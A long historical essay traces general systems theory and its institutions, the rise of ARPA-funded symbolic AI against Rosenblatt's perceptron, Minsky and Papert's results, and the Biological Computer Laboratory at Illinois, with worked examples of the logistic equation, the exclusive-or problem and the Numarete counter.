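
In *General System Theory*, von Bertalanffy (1968) insisted that he had conceived the theory before cybernetics existed. In the 1920s he argued that biologists who studied organisms part by part were missing how the parts were organized. He published a theory of the organism as an open system in 1940. His first statement of the general theory was in proof at a German philosophy journal around 1945 when the war destroyed the issue.

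Von Bertalanffy wanted a theory of systems that exchange matter with their surroundings. Conventional physical chemistry dealt with sealed vessels, in which chemicals react until they reach equilibrium and the process stops. An organism keeps going because it takes in and gives off matter, so its substance changes while its form stays much the same.

Feedback was less important in general systems theory than in Wiener's theory. Drack and Pouvreau (2015), in *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*, explain that Bertalanffy distinguished two sorts of regulation. Primary regulation comes from all the parts of a system acting on one another. Secondary regulation needs fixed machinery, such as the arrangement that holds body temperature steady. He thought that organisms begin with the primary sort and build the machinery as they develop, which makes them more efficient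 but less adaptable. In 1951 he concluded that cybernetics was only a part of general system theory, while some cyberneticians thought the reverse. Ashby's view was somewhere between the two, since he too wrote that the concept of feedback was inadequate for systems with many internal connections.

### One equation in three sciences

Von Bertalanffy described a system as a set of quantities, each changing at a rate that may depend on all the others. With only one quantity, *x*, the rate of change d*x*/d*t* depends on *x* alone. He wrote this unknown dependence as a series in powers of *x*. The series has no constant term if nothing can grow from nothing. The first term alone gives exponential growth, as with money at compound interest. With a second term that slows growth, the equation becomes

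d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − *bx*².

Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 0.01 and *x* starts at 10. The second term makes little difference at first and a huge difference later:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* with the first term only | 10 | 27 | 74 | 201 | 546 | 4,034 |
| *x* with both terms | 10 | 23 | 45 | 69 | 86 | 98 |

Growth stops when *ax* equals *bx*², at *x* = *a*/*b*, or 100 here. If *x* starts at 200, it shrinks to 100. Von Bertalanffy used the word equifinality for reaching the same end from different starting points, and he thought it typical of living things. Unlike a heating system with a thermostat, this system needs no part that measures how far *x* is from 100. A cybernetician could answer that the *bx*² term is negative feedback, and Drack and Pouvreau agree that von Bertalanffy's equations contain feedback in Ashby's broad sense.

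Von Bertalanffy applied the logistic law to human populations with limited resources, as Pierre Verhulst had in 1838, and to chemical reactions whose product speeds up its own formation. It can also describe a market in which owners of a new product recommend it to people who have not bought it. The same solution to the equation applies to all three. In each case growth is fastest at half the final level, and a good fit to early figures gives an estimate of that level.

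The ecologist, the chemist and the economist still have to find out what *a* and *b* stand for. In the reaction, let *T* be the fixed total of raw material and product. If the product forms at a rate proportional both to the product present and to the raw material left, then

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*(*T* − *x*) = *kTx* − *kx*².

So *a* is *kT* and *b* is *k*. If the chemist starts with twice the total, the reaction at first grows twice as fast, and the ceiling doubles. The same is true of the market, where *T* is the number of possible buyers. But if an ecologist doubles the food for a few uncrowded animals, their growth may not change at first, because they were already breeding as fast as they could. In that case *a* stays the same and *b* halves, which also doubles the ceiling. The original data could fit the same curve in all three cases, so nobody could use the curve alone to predict the effect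 of doubling the supply.

Von Bertalanffy also noted that when two parts of a body each grow exponentially at their own rate, the size of one is proportional to a power of the size of the other. Across wide groups of animals, the energy an animal uses at rest rises roughly as the two-thirds power of its weight, so an animal eight times as heavy uses about four times as much. In snails and some insect larvae, energy use is proportional to weight. He saw the same form in Vilfredo Pareto's law of incomes, and suggested that people take shares of the national income much as organs take shares of a body's growth, according to their "economic abilities". He offered no way to measure these abilities, though biologists can weigh organs.

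### The Society for General Systems Research

In 1953 the economist Kenneth Boulding wrote to von Bertalanffy that he had reached much the same conclusion from the social sciences. He was sure many others had too, but said they were scattered and did not know one another. The next year both men were at the new Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in Palo Alto, California, with the mathematical biologist Anatol Rapoport and the neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard, who had warned the Macy group about models that no experiment could check.

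General systems theory also had a rich patron, since the Ford Foundation had created the center. *Thinking in systems* (O'Neil, 2025) reports that von Bertalanffy and Boulding won financial support from the center by promising to solve "problems of organization" and unify the social sciences, a promise that suited the foundation's mission.

The four men planned a society. Some seventy people met in Berkeley that December to form it, under the auspices of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to *History*, an account by the society's successor, the International Society for the Systems Sciences. They first called it the Society for the Advancement of General Systems Theory, then renamed it the Society for General Systems Research in 1955. Troncale, a later managing director, says the new name was meant to sound less like a special interest group and more like science.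 The society aimed to find laws and models that held in more than one field, help researchers transfer them between fields, and save people from working out the same theory twice.

From 1956 the Society for General Systems Research was an affiliate of the American Association for the Advancement of Science and met alongside it each year. The society's yearbook, *General Systems*, printed many kinds of working papers, and von Bertalanffy said it deliberately had no rigid policy. In the first volume he and Boulding debated what thinking in systems meant and what politics it implied. Local groups formed in the United States and later in Europe. In 1967 a symposium in Detroit on general systems theory in psychiatry filled a room for 1,500 people, and hundreds stood all morning.

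Cyberneticians also joined the systems society. Ashby was its third president, from 1962 to 1964, and Beer and von Foerster were later presidents. Umpleby (2008) recalls in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* that the American Society for Cybernetics held no meetings in the late 1970s, and that people from von Foerster's laboratory went to the systems society's meetings instead. The systems society took its present name in 1988. It has 523 members, according to the International Federation for Systems Research's *Systems Sciences*, while Umpleby writes that the cybernetics society usually had fewer than 400.

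### The Mental Health Research Institute at Michigan

General systems theory also gained an institute with its own building, which the Macy group never had. In 1955 Raymond Waggoner, who chaired psychiatry at the University of Michigan, invited James Grier Miller to set up an interdisciplinary institute for the behavioral sciences. Miller, who chaired psychology at the University of Chicago, brought Gerard and Rapoport with him to Michigan. Hammond (2003), in *The Science of Synthesis*, counts Miller as the fifth founder of the systems society.

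Miller wanted to name the new institute for behavioral science, but the university's president, Harlan Hatcher, persuaded him that "mental health" would be better for continued funding, according to The University Record's *Dr. James Grier Miller* (2003). Hatcher was probably right. The Michigan legislature established the institute, as SNAC's *University of Michigan. Mental Health Research Institute* records. The federal government was to pay about half the cost of the building, and in March 1958 the university was waiting for the legislature to vote on a similar sum, according to Michigan Daily's *Mental Health Institute Asks New Home* (1958). The building opened in 1960.

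Miller's aims went well beyond mental health. He told a student reporter that the concepts of the social sciences could ultimately be translated directly into the words of the physical sciences (Dingler, *MHRI Plans Research In Behavioral Science*, 1955). He wanted a general theory of behavior and admitted it would be rudimentary at first.

By 1958 the institute had 22 professional staff, some still working in an old boarding house. They studied how tranquilizers and stimulants affected human performance. In another study, people pressed buttons in different orders on a machine like a pinball table, trying to light a central bulb. Small groups took longer than individuals but asked fewer unnecessary questions. The staff used another machine to give people first as much information as they could handle and then slightly more.

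The institute offered seminars and laboratory experience to medical and graduate students, psychiatry residents and postdoctoral researchers. This was more than the Macy conferences had offered, but medical students and psychiatry residents were already training for another profession. Umpleby calls the institute the leading American center for general systems research in these years.

Miller left in 1967 to become provost of Cleveland State University, and in 1978 he published *Living Systems*, which attempted to describe cells, organs, groups and societies in one framework. Under his successors the institute remained interdisciplinary but increasingly concentrated on neuroscience. The University of Michigan renamed it after molecular and behavioral neuroscience in 2005, and since 2019 it has been the Michigan Neuroscience Institute. It now has more than 170 members in over 30 departments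 and institutes, according to its *About MNI* page.

Miller's institute had posts, students and money that outlasted him, which is most of what an established field needs. But the legislature had set it up for mental health, and later directors could serve that purpose without general systems theory. Hatcher's choice of name probably both helped the institute survive and made it easier for the theory to disappear from it.

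### Berlinski's criticism

David Berlinski, a philosopher who also wrote on mathematics, argued in his 1976 book *On Systems Analysis* that systems theorists had borrowed mathematical notation without getting real results from it. Critics had also accused cybernetics of loose analogy, but general systems theory was more vulnerable to Berlinski's version of the charge because von Bertalanffy relied on equations to show that general laws existed.

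Von Bertalanffy's derivation of the growth law shows the difficulty. Almost any smooth rule for growth that slows as *x* increases will look like *ax* − *bx*² while *x* is small, because those are the first two terms of its series. This helps explain why the curve turns up in so many fields, but it is a fact about series rather than about populations or markets. Near the ceiling of 100, *x* is far from zero, so the terms he dropped may matter a great deal. He called his examples mathematically trivial and said he used them to show that a scientist could reach some laws of nature in a purely formal way.

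Von Bertalanffy died in 1972, four years before Berlinski's book, but he had already answered similar objections. Some critics said he had only discovered that mathematics applies to many things, just as two and two make four for both apples and galaxies. He replied that the important problems were new and involved a large but limited number of interacting parts. Physicists had good methods for a few isolated causes and for the averages of countless molecules, but not for cases in between.

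Bertalanffy answered the charge that his theory rested on analogy by noting that Newton's law of gravitation covers an apple, the planets and the tides, though these have little else in common. This comparison is weaker than it looks. The same force, with the same constant, acts in all three cases, so a laboratory measurement helps predict an orbit, but measuring how fast bacteria breed does not help predict radio sales.

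Other critics complained that the theory explained nothing in detail. Von Bertalanffy replied that it offered what the economist Friedrich Hayek called "explanation in principle". Economics did the same, he argued, and its professors are not usually millionaires. He also called the theory a working hypothesis and warned against treating it as finished too early. This was a reasonable defence of a young science, but it gave universities no strong reason to hire a professor of general systems.

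The systems scientist George Klir defended the field differently. In a passage that Drack and Pouvreau quote, he said that systems science is not a science in the ordinary sense, because it studies the structures of knowledge found in other sciences. This position avoids Berlinski's complaint about empty claims, since Klir did not claim to discover facts about growth. But it brings the field close to mathematics and computing, which already had departments.

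Cosma Shalizi, who also doubted that cybernetics had a subject of its own, is harsher about general systems theory. In his online notebook *General Systems Theory* (1997), he asks why people find a general theory of systems more respectable than a "theory of things in general". He grants that some of its advocates did worthwhile work, but gives the theory no credit for it. One of von Bertalanffy's own examples supports Shalizi's view. The biochemist Benno Hess used a computer and more than 100 equations to model the fourteen steps by which a cell breaks down sugar. His model showed the value of thinking about many interacting parts, but he needed to know the chemistry of the cell to build it.

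### Two movements with few departments

General systems theory did not do much better than cybernetics at winning departments, even though by 1960 it had a yearbook, an institute with laboratories, and a society that could continue after any one grant ended. This suggests that cybernetics did not win few departments mainly because the Macy Foundation paid only for conferences. Quarrels between founders don't explain general systems theory's result either, since nothing like Wiener's break with McCulloch seems to have divided von Bertalanffy and his allies.

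The comparison is imperfect because Gerard and Ashby took part in both movements, and the movements appealed to many of the same people in the same decades. Fellowships might have helped cybernetics, and the break at MIT did harm it. But general systems theory did not have those particular problems and still had much the same difficulty winning departments and lasting funding, which suggests that conferences and personalities were not the main reason.

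Both movements asked universities to support a subject that overlapped with nearly every existing department. Umpleby writes that cybernetics programs usually closed when their founders retired. A lack of teaching material was not the main obstacle for general systems theory, since Klir's *Trends in General System Theory* (1972) offered enough for a two-semester course, with problems for students. A few places taught systems for a long time, notably the Open University in Britain, where such teaching spanned five decades from 1971, according to a title listed by RePEc.

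In 1968 von Bertalanffy noted that "systems science" was quickly entering the university curriculum, mostly as a branch of engineering closely tied to computing. He complained that this technical training was turning a cure for overspecialization into another academic specialty. He hoped instead to educate scientific generalists, but they would have had to find jobs in departments that hired specialists.

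## The rivalry with symbolic artificial intelligence, 1955 to 1970

Artificial intelligence (AI) overlapped with older departments about as much as cybernetics did, but it won large and renewable funding within a decade. In August 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of work on thinking machines. His co-applicants were Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), the four conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Symbolic AI, in which researchers program computers to manipulate symbols according to rules, came to dominate the new field.

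### The choice of name

The Dartmouth proposal was broadly compatible with cybernetics. One of its seven topics was how to arrange model nerve cells so that they form concepts, and it credited earlier work by Pitts, McCulloch and Uttley. Minsky had written his doctoral thesis on nerve nets and built a machine that simulated learning in them. Rochester had simulated nerve nets on computers.

McCarthy invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics, as he explained some thirty years later in a review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the cyberneticians' concentration on analogue feedback was misguided. He also wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him.

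McCarthy recalled this years later, and his memory for details was imperfect. He remembered asking the foundation for $15,000, while the Rockefeller Archive Center gives the sum as $13,500. But he had no obvious motive to make up his feelings about Wiener. He had another reason for the name. He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume titled *Automata Studies*. Many of the papers struck him as pedestrian, and he wanted a bolder name for the summer project.

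In an article on the origins of the conference, based on unpublished archives, Kline describes the relationships between cybernetics, automata studies and AI in the 1950s as complex. The guest list supports this description, since McCarthy expected Bigelow and the Ratio Club's Donald MacKay to stay for the whole summer. MacKay did not come, but Bigelow gave a talk, and one participant's notes also list McCulloch and Ashby. Wiener appears neither in those notes nor on a list of 47 people interested in AI that McCarthy drew up afterwards, although at least eight of them worked at MIT, as Wiener did. McCarthy seems to have wanted to avoid Wiener much more than he wanted to avoid other cyberneticians.

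The meeting in the summer of 1956 was as informal as the Macy conferences and even smaller, with three to about eight people at a typical session. Its main novelty was the emphasis on programming. McCarthy said that Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch, Ashby and MacKay had not thought of AI as a matter of programming computers rather than building machines. Turing had, and he had urged this approach on Ashby.

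Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, of the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, came to Dartmouth with a program that already worked, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*. Other researchers could run such a program, see where it failed and change a few lines, which was much easier than rebuilding a homeostat.

### ARPA's money

The Rockefeller Foundation gave McCarthy $7,500, enough for five weeks. Robert Morison, the officer in charge, called it "a modest gamble". Eight years earlier the same foundation had granted Wiener and Rosenblueth $27,500, so AI did not begin with richer patrons than cybernetics had.

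In 1957 McCarthy and Minsky started an AI project at MIT. Jerome Wiesner verbally agreed to give them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they supervised some of his laboratory's graduate students. McCulloch's group had joined the same laboratory six years earlier.

The scale of funding changed in 1962, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened an office for computing research under J. C. R. Licklider. Licklider had spoken to the Macy group about distorted speech in 1950. McCarthy recalled that around 1960 Licklider had complained to the Air Force's scientific advisers that the military was building huge command systems without supporting the basic science behind them. ARPA offered Licklider an office and a budget if he would run it.

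Licklider and his successors concentrated their AI money on a few centres. MIT and Carnegie came first, and Stanford joined them after McCarthy moved there in 1963. In 1965 ARPA raised Stanford's allocation, which paid for better computers and five large team projects. At MIT, Project MAC, a programme to let many people share one computer, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. The sociologist James Fleck estimated that ARPA supplied about 75 per cent of American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964. Newell wrote in 1984 that nothing like it had been "in our wildest imaginings".

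The armed services supported neural networks on a smaller scale. A neural network is a set of simple connected units, modelled loosely on nerve cells, that can learn by changing the strength of its connections. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research said the navy could offer a project about $40,000 or $50,000 in the 1960s. If he meant per year, the AI researchers in Project MAC had at least fifteen times as much. The navy also backed symposia on self-organizing systems, and the army paid for a neural network project at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) from 1960 to 1966.

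Denicoff's figure may overstate the gap. At a memorial for Frank Rosenblatt, the leading neural network researcher, a senior colleague at Cornell said that Rosenblatt had once received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants. Some of that probably paid for his experiments on memory in rats, and speakers at memorials tend to exaggerate. But if the colleague was even roughly right, renewing grants was a bigger problem for Rosenblatt than the size of his early ones.

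McCarthy thought AI would have grown much more slowly if he had needed to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and psychologists to fund it. Licklider hardly consulted such people. A programme manager who already believes in a subject can support it for years before it impresses anybody else. By contrast, cyberneticians such as von Foerster at Illinois had to send proposals to reviewers who were sometimes hostile.

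ARPA's money also brought students to AI. The National Research Council reports that enrolments at the AI centres grew rapidly in the first decade of funding, and that AI at Carnegie moved out of the business school into what became an autonomous department of computer science. AI seldom got a department under its own name, but a history column in Communications of the ACM observes that it was a key part of the emergence of computer science as an academic discipline. AI researchers could therefore train students in a department whose graduates employers wanted, while cyberneticians and general systems theorists usually could not.

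### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Rosenblatt, who had been Minsky's classmate at the Bronx High School of Science, worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. In July 1958 he and the navy presented his perceptron to the press in Washington. Nobody had yet built the machine, so an IBM computer simulated it. The simulation learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field and was right 97 times out of 100. *The New York Times* reported that the navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Rosenblatt later compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", though he too had predicted that perceptrons would recognize people and call out their names.

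In the perceptron, a grid of light sensors fed a layer of intermediate units through fixed connections, which Rosenblatt chose at random. The intermediate units fed an output unit through connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The output unit added up the weights of all its active inputs and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. With two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1, it fired when

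*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *t*.

With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the unit computes "and", because it fires only when both inputs are on. With a threshold of 0.5 it computes "or".

The machine learned by correcting its errors. In a simple version of the rule, the trainer adds 1 to the weight of every active input if the unit fails to fire when it should, and subtracts 1 if it fires when it should not. Rosenblatt claimed that if any set of weights could do a task, a procedure of this kind would find one after a finite number of corrections. Minsky did not believe this at first, but later agreed that it was mathematically correct.

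Some tasks have no such set of weights. The best-known is "one or the other but not both", which logicians call exclusive or. Suppose both weights start at 0 and the threshold stays at 0.5:

| Inputs on | Should it fire? | Total | Does it fire? | Weights after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | Yes | 0 | No | 1 and 0 |
| Second only | Yes | 0 | No | 1 and 1 |
| Both | No | 2 | Yes | 0 and 0 |

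After three corrections the weights are back where they started, and the machine will go round the same circle for ever.

A different threshold or smaller corrections would not help. The unit must not fire when both inputs are off, so *t* cannot be negative. It must fire when either input is on alone, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each exceed *t*. But then their sum exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit also fires when both are on.

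An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. With the other two weights at 1 and the threshold at 0.5, the total is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so the output is always right. The difficulty was getting a machine to find such an arrangement for itself, because the output unit's error doesn't show which of the earlier connections to change.

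Neural network researchers knew this long before 1969. J. K. Hawkins used the exclusive-or function to explain the limit in a 1961 review. A year later Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train earlier layers. He also admitted that the simple perceptron classified shapes by how much they overlapped on the grid. A square on the left and a square on the right had no points in common, so training on one taught the machine nothing about the other. He thought the hardest problems were separating a figure from its background and recognizing relations such as one shape being inside another.

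The SRI group's machine, Minos, which had 6,600 adjustable weights, had similar trouble. In one test the researchers showed it 75 slides of military map symbols, five of each of 15 kinds. When the projector broke after 75 rounds of training, Minos was still getting about five slides wrong in each round. The researchers had tested it only on slides it had already seen, so it would probably have done worse on new ones.

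### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Seymour Papert, a South African mathematician who came to MIT in 1963, spent several years working out exactly what perceptrons could not do. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, they allowed each intermediate unit to compute anything from its inputs, but limited how many points of the grid it could receive input from. They then asked how high that limit had to be for the output unit to do a given task by adding up weights.

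One task was parity, or deciding whether the number of lit points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that at least one intermediate unit must take input from every point on the grid. With two points, parity is exclusive or again, and the extra unit that solved it took input from both. With 400 points, some unit must take input from all 400, which removes the advantage of combining many units that each use only a few points.

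They also proved that the machine cannot always determine whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. Whatever the limit on the number of points each unit receives, a large enough grid will contain figures that the machine misclassifies. A small gap can cut a long winding line in two, and a unit that receives only the points around the gap has no information about whether the two ends join somewhere else.

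Both proofs concern machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert had no proof that training several layers would fail, only a pessimistic "intuitive judgement". Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that they had treated an interim design as the final one. The objection was fair, but Block could not show how to train the larger machines either. His best argument was that their capabilities were still mostly unexplored.

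*Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter from a university course, compares these results with what people concluded from them. Many readers decided that all neural networks were a dead end, which the chapter calls the most consequential misinterpretation in the history of AI. It also says that funding agencies received the simple message that perceptrons do not work. But the agencies had begun to lose interest some years before the book came out.

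### Whether the book ended the funding

By 1969 two of the three main American neural network projects had stopped. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had tried repeatedly to train networks with several adjustable layers and failed. Around 1965 Widrow turned to adaptive filters, which used the same learning rule as his networks and reduced the average squared error, the measure Wiener and Bigelow had used for their predictor. The filters worked, and engineers later used them to cancel echoes on telephone lines and speed up modems. Widrow therefore had a good reason, unrelated to Minsky, to leave neural networks.

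The SRI group's army contract ended in January 1966. Charles Rosen, who led the group, recalled that each small advance was getting harder. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach its members the programming language of symbolic AI, and began planning a mobile robot called Shakey. Rosen said it took him a year and a half to two years to persuade ARPA to fund the robot, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons.

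In his last years Rosenblatt was still planning a perceptron that would see, hear and speak, called Tobermory after a talking cat in a short story. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had already failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. He thought Rosenblatt was doing traditional science and could not promise the practical results that ARPA wanted. Rosenblatt also had no security clearance, because he had been involved in the peace movement during the Korean War.

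Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday. A colleague at his memorial blamed his funding troubles on the Mansfield Amendment, a 1969 law that barred the military from paying for research without a direct relation to a military function. The law probably ended his remaining funding, but it came too late to explain why he never got a large grant.

These dates show that the book did not end the funding, but Minsky and Papert may still bear some responsibility. Minsky had been arguing with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, and many researchers remembered the quarrels as a great spectator sport. Minsky also consulted for the SRI group, and Rosen said that he "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Papert later admitted that he and Minsky had acted partly because they thought neural networks were wasting money and effort.

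In 1981 Minsky said that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that the book had put a stop to them. He later said that perceptron research was already dead by the time SRI gave it up in the mid-1960s, which fits the dates better.

In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that the official history, in which Minsky and Papert had shown that researchers must abandon neural networks, became standard because symbolic AI was a rising institution that needed to justify itself. If the networks had been impossible, nobody needed to defend ARPA's funding decisions. Olazaran points out that researchers rewrote this history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

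This account seems right about how the book was used, but it can understate the technical problem. Widrow, Rosen and Rosenblatt all wanted to train several layers, but none could do so reliably. More money might have kept people working on the problem, but Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's navy grant, doubted that it would have helped and thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time.

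### Whether AI defeated cybernetics

Papert later retold the rivalry as a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the website Daily Papert. Two sister sciences get on well until a rich new monarch, Lord DARPA, arrives in the early sixties. (The agency was then called ARPA.) The sister who builds her models from computer programs wants his money for herself, so she has Minsky and Papert sent to kill the other, like the huntsman in Snow White.

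Until the early 1960s, cybernetics and symbolic AI were hard to tell apart. Newell remembered that everyone interested in mechanical minds knew each other's work and went to the same conferences. The two sides also shared many sponsors. According to Communications of the ACM, the same naval office funded Rosenblatt's laboratory and Minsky's early work at MIT, which the Air Force also supported. McCarthy reported that McCulloch and Pitts had influenced Minsky, but that Wiener and von Neumann had not.

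The two sides drew apart as symbolic AI grew. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman published *Computers and Thought*, the most important early collection of AI papers, and left out neural networks. They called the rival approach "neural cybernetics" and judged its progress "barely discernible". They had some grounds for this, but the competition was uneven because symbolic researchers at the ARPA centres had large digital computers, while the SRI group had no computer for its simulations until 1964.

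Symbolic AI therefore defeated one branch of cybernetics, the attempt to build intelligent machines from self-organizing networks. AI is much harder to blame for the fate of the whole field. The Macy conferences had ended and Wiener had broken with McCulloch before anyone used the name artificial intelligence at Dartmouth. ARPA's AI programme did not compete with Beer for clients. General systems theorists did not try to build thinking machines, and they had just as much trouble winning departments.

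AI probably did cybernetics the most harm by giving ambitious students an alternative. By 1965 a student who wanted to build a thinking machine could join an AI group with a large computer, a supervisor and several years of money, while cybernetics had only a few scattered laboratories whose grants might not last.

### The return of neural networks

Some researchers kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, more of them in Europe than in the United States. The approach revived in the 1980s, helped by cheaper computing and backpropagation, the kind of rule for adjusting weights that Rosenblatt and Widrow had lacked. Backpropagation replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth response, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. The program then works backwards from the output error, calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to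 it, and adjusts them all slightly.

Networks trained this way, with many more layers, are the basis of modern AI. *Communications of the ACM* calls the change a profound break with the methods behind earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI. Interest in Rosenblatt's machine has also revived, and Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) have published a book called *Perceptron*. *Intelligence is not Artificial* suggests that, given their history, neural networks should perhaps be called cybernetics.

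It is reasonable to trace neural networks back to cybernetics. McCulloch and Pitts described networks of simple units in 1943, and a network that learns by reducing its error uses feedback. Rosenblatt was also right that machines could learn to recognize things without a programmer writing the rules, and that networks with several layers were worth pursuing.

The success of neural networks lends much less support to the rest of cybernetics. It is no evidence that one theory can explain brains, factories and societies, and it does not make Ashby's random search any faster. Minsky and Papert's theorems are also still true of the machines they studied. Bottou (2017), in *Foreword, Perceptrons*, thinks that whether Minsky and Papert's book killed perceptron research is "the wrong question". He would rather ask what they saw was missing from the networks of the 1960s, because he suspects that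 deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, still lacks it.

McCarthy was right about programming, since modern neural networks are mostly programs running on digital computers. The field also kept the name he gave it after its methods changed. Students now learn about neural networks as part of AI, usually in the computer science departments that ARPA's money helped to build.

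## The Biological Computer Laboratory at Illinois

While ARPA was building up symbolic AI at three universities, American cybernetics had one laboratory of its own. Heinz von Foerster opened the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) in the Department of Electrical Engineering at the University of Illinois on 1 January 1958. For more than ten years it had research staff, machines and graduate students, with the US Air Force as its main supporter. Between the start of 1969 and the end of 1970, it went from six grants to one. The dates of the grants only partly support the usual explanation, a law called the Mansfield Amendment.

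### Staff, visitors and symposia

Von Foerster had come to Illinois in 1949 to run a laboratory for electron tubes, a job McCulloch helped him get. As transistors began to replace tubes, he took a sabbatical and studied physiology with McCulloch and Rosenblueth. The university then let him set up the new laboratory as he saw fit, as the historian Albert Müller recounts in *A Brief History of the BCL*.

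Ashby was the best-known member of the staff. The University of Illinois Archives date his professorship from 1960 to 1970, while Müller says he was there from 1961 to 1972. Gotthard Günther, a philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany, arrived in 1961 on McCulloch's recommendation and became a permanent professor in 1967. He worked on logics with truth values beyond true and false. Gordon Pask and Alex Andrew came from Britain as visiting professors.

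The laboratory also became a centre for two new movements. The first studied self-organizing systems, whose order arises from interactions among their parts and with their surroundings, without a central plan. Such systems seem to violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder increases overall. At the movement's first conference, in 1959, von Foerster answered that an organism takes in energy and order from its environment, so it can become more ordered while the world as a whole becomes less so. He also developed the idea that random disturbance can help a system settle into a more ordered state, which he called "order from noise".

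According to Asaro's *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s*, McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon attended that conference alongside McCulloch, Pask and Rosenblatt. In June 1960 von Foerster's group held its own symposium at Allerton House, near the university, with the Navy's support.

The second movement was bionics, the design of machines on principles taken from living things. Jack Steele, an Air Force flight surgeon and psychiatrist, coined the word in 1958, and the first bionics symposium followed in September 1960. Its emblem was a scalpel and a soldering iron joined by an integral sign. Steele complained that biologists believed they knew nothing useful yet, that engineers found biology messy, and that mathematicians left out everything interesting about the nerve cell. Von Foerster wrote the preface to the proceedings and promoted the movement energetically.

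Both movements faded as digital computers became cheaper. By the late 1960s, simulations dominated the conferences. Anyone who wanted to repeat an experiment from Illinois might first have to spend months building the machine, and even then two hand-built copies might behave differently.

### The Numarete

The laboratory's easiest machine to understand was the Numarete, which counted opaque objects laid on a square field of photocells and displayed the total. Paul Weston, then a graduate student in electrical engineering, designed it and built it with three helpers for about $1,200. The field was 12 by 12 photocells in the first version and 20 by 20 in a later one.

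Each photocell had a circuit that also received signals from its two neighbours. Let a shaded cell count as 1 and a lit cell as 0. The circuit doubles the value of its own cell and subtracts the values of the neighbours. An object that covers the second, third and fourth cells of a row gives these results:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
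| Result | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the middle of the object the terms cancel, and each end gives 1. An object only one cell wide gives 2. So the positive results add up to the number of ends, and half of that is the number of objects crossing the row.

An object usually crosses several rows, so a second step must prevent the machine from counting it more than once. *New Scientist* printed a picture with a rule for this, which Asaro reproduces. The rule adds up the changes in the number of ends from one strip to the next, ignoring their signs, and divides the total by four. A solid object that crosses three strips, with an empty strip on each side, gives 0, 2, 2, 2 and 0 ends. The changes add up to 4, so the count is 1.

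Asaro writes that the Numarete could also count objects with holes in them, but the rule just given would count a ring as two objects. A ring gives 0, 2, 4, 2 and 0 ends, so the changes add up to 8. Either the circuits did more than the picture shows or Asaro overstates what the machine could do.

The machine processed the rows one at a time to save money, but did all the calculations for a row at once. Either version needed a fifth of a second, whatever the number of objects. Asaro calls this comparable to a person's speed, while Hutchinson (2004), in *Von Foerster made Illinois a cybernetics "nerve center"*, writes that the larger version easily outperformed a person. The group planned a field of 400 by 400 cells, which would have far outperformed any human, but the Navy withdrew its money. The Numarete was an excellent demonstration of parallel computing, but von Foerster and his colleagues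 often described it as a toy, and it's hard to see who would have paid for the bigger version.

The Dynamic Signal Analyzer had a more obvious use. It imitated the way researchers then thought the inner ear separates sounds, and it could sharpen the pitch of a sound as it arrived. The Air Force commissioned it and took it to Wright-Patterson, its base in Ohio. Weston later said he did not know what experiments anyone did with it there. Müller concludes that the laboratory never supplied anything the military used or thought valuable.

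### Graduates and the Whole University Catalog

The laboratory had students, which qualifies the claim that American cybernetics had none. Murray Babcock earned a doctorate in electrical engineering there in 1960 by building the Adaptive Reorganizing Automaton, a network whose connections carried signals more strongly the more it used them. George Zopf was another engineer, Crayton Walker was taking a master's degree in psychology, and Albert Mullin studied mathematics and philosophy. Stuart Umpleby, who later wrote about the field's history, was also a student there. Hutchinson counts dozens of master's and doctoral theses in all, and notes that Weston and Babcock later joined the electrical engineering faculty.

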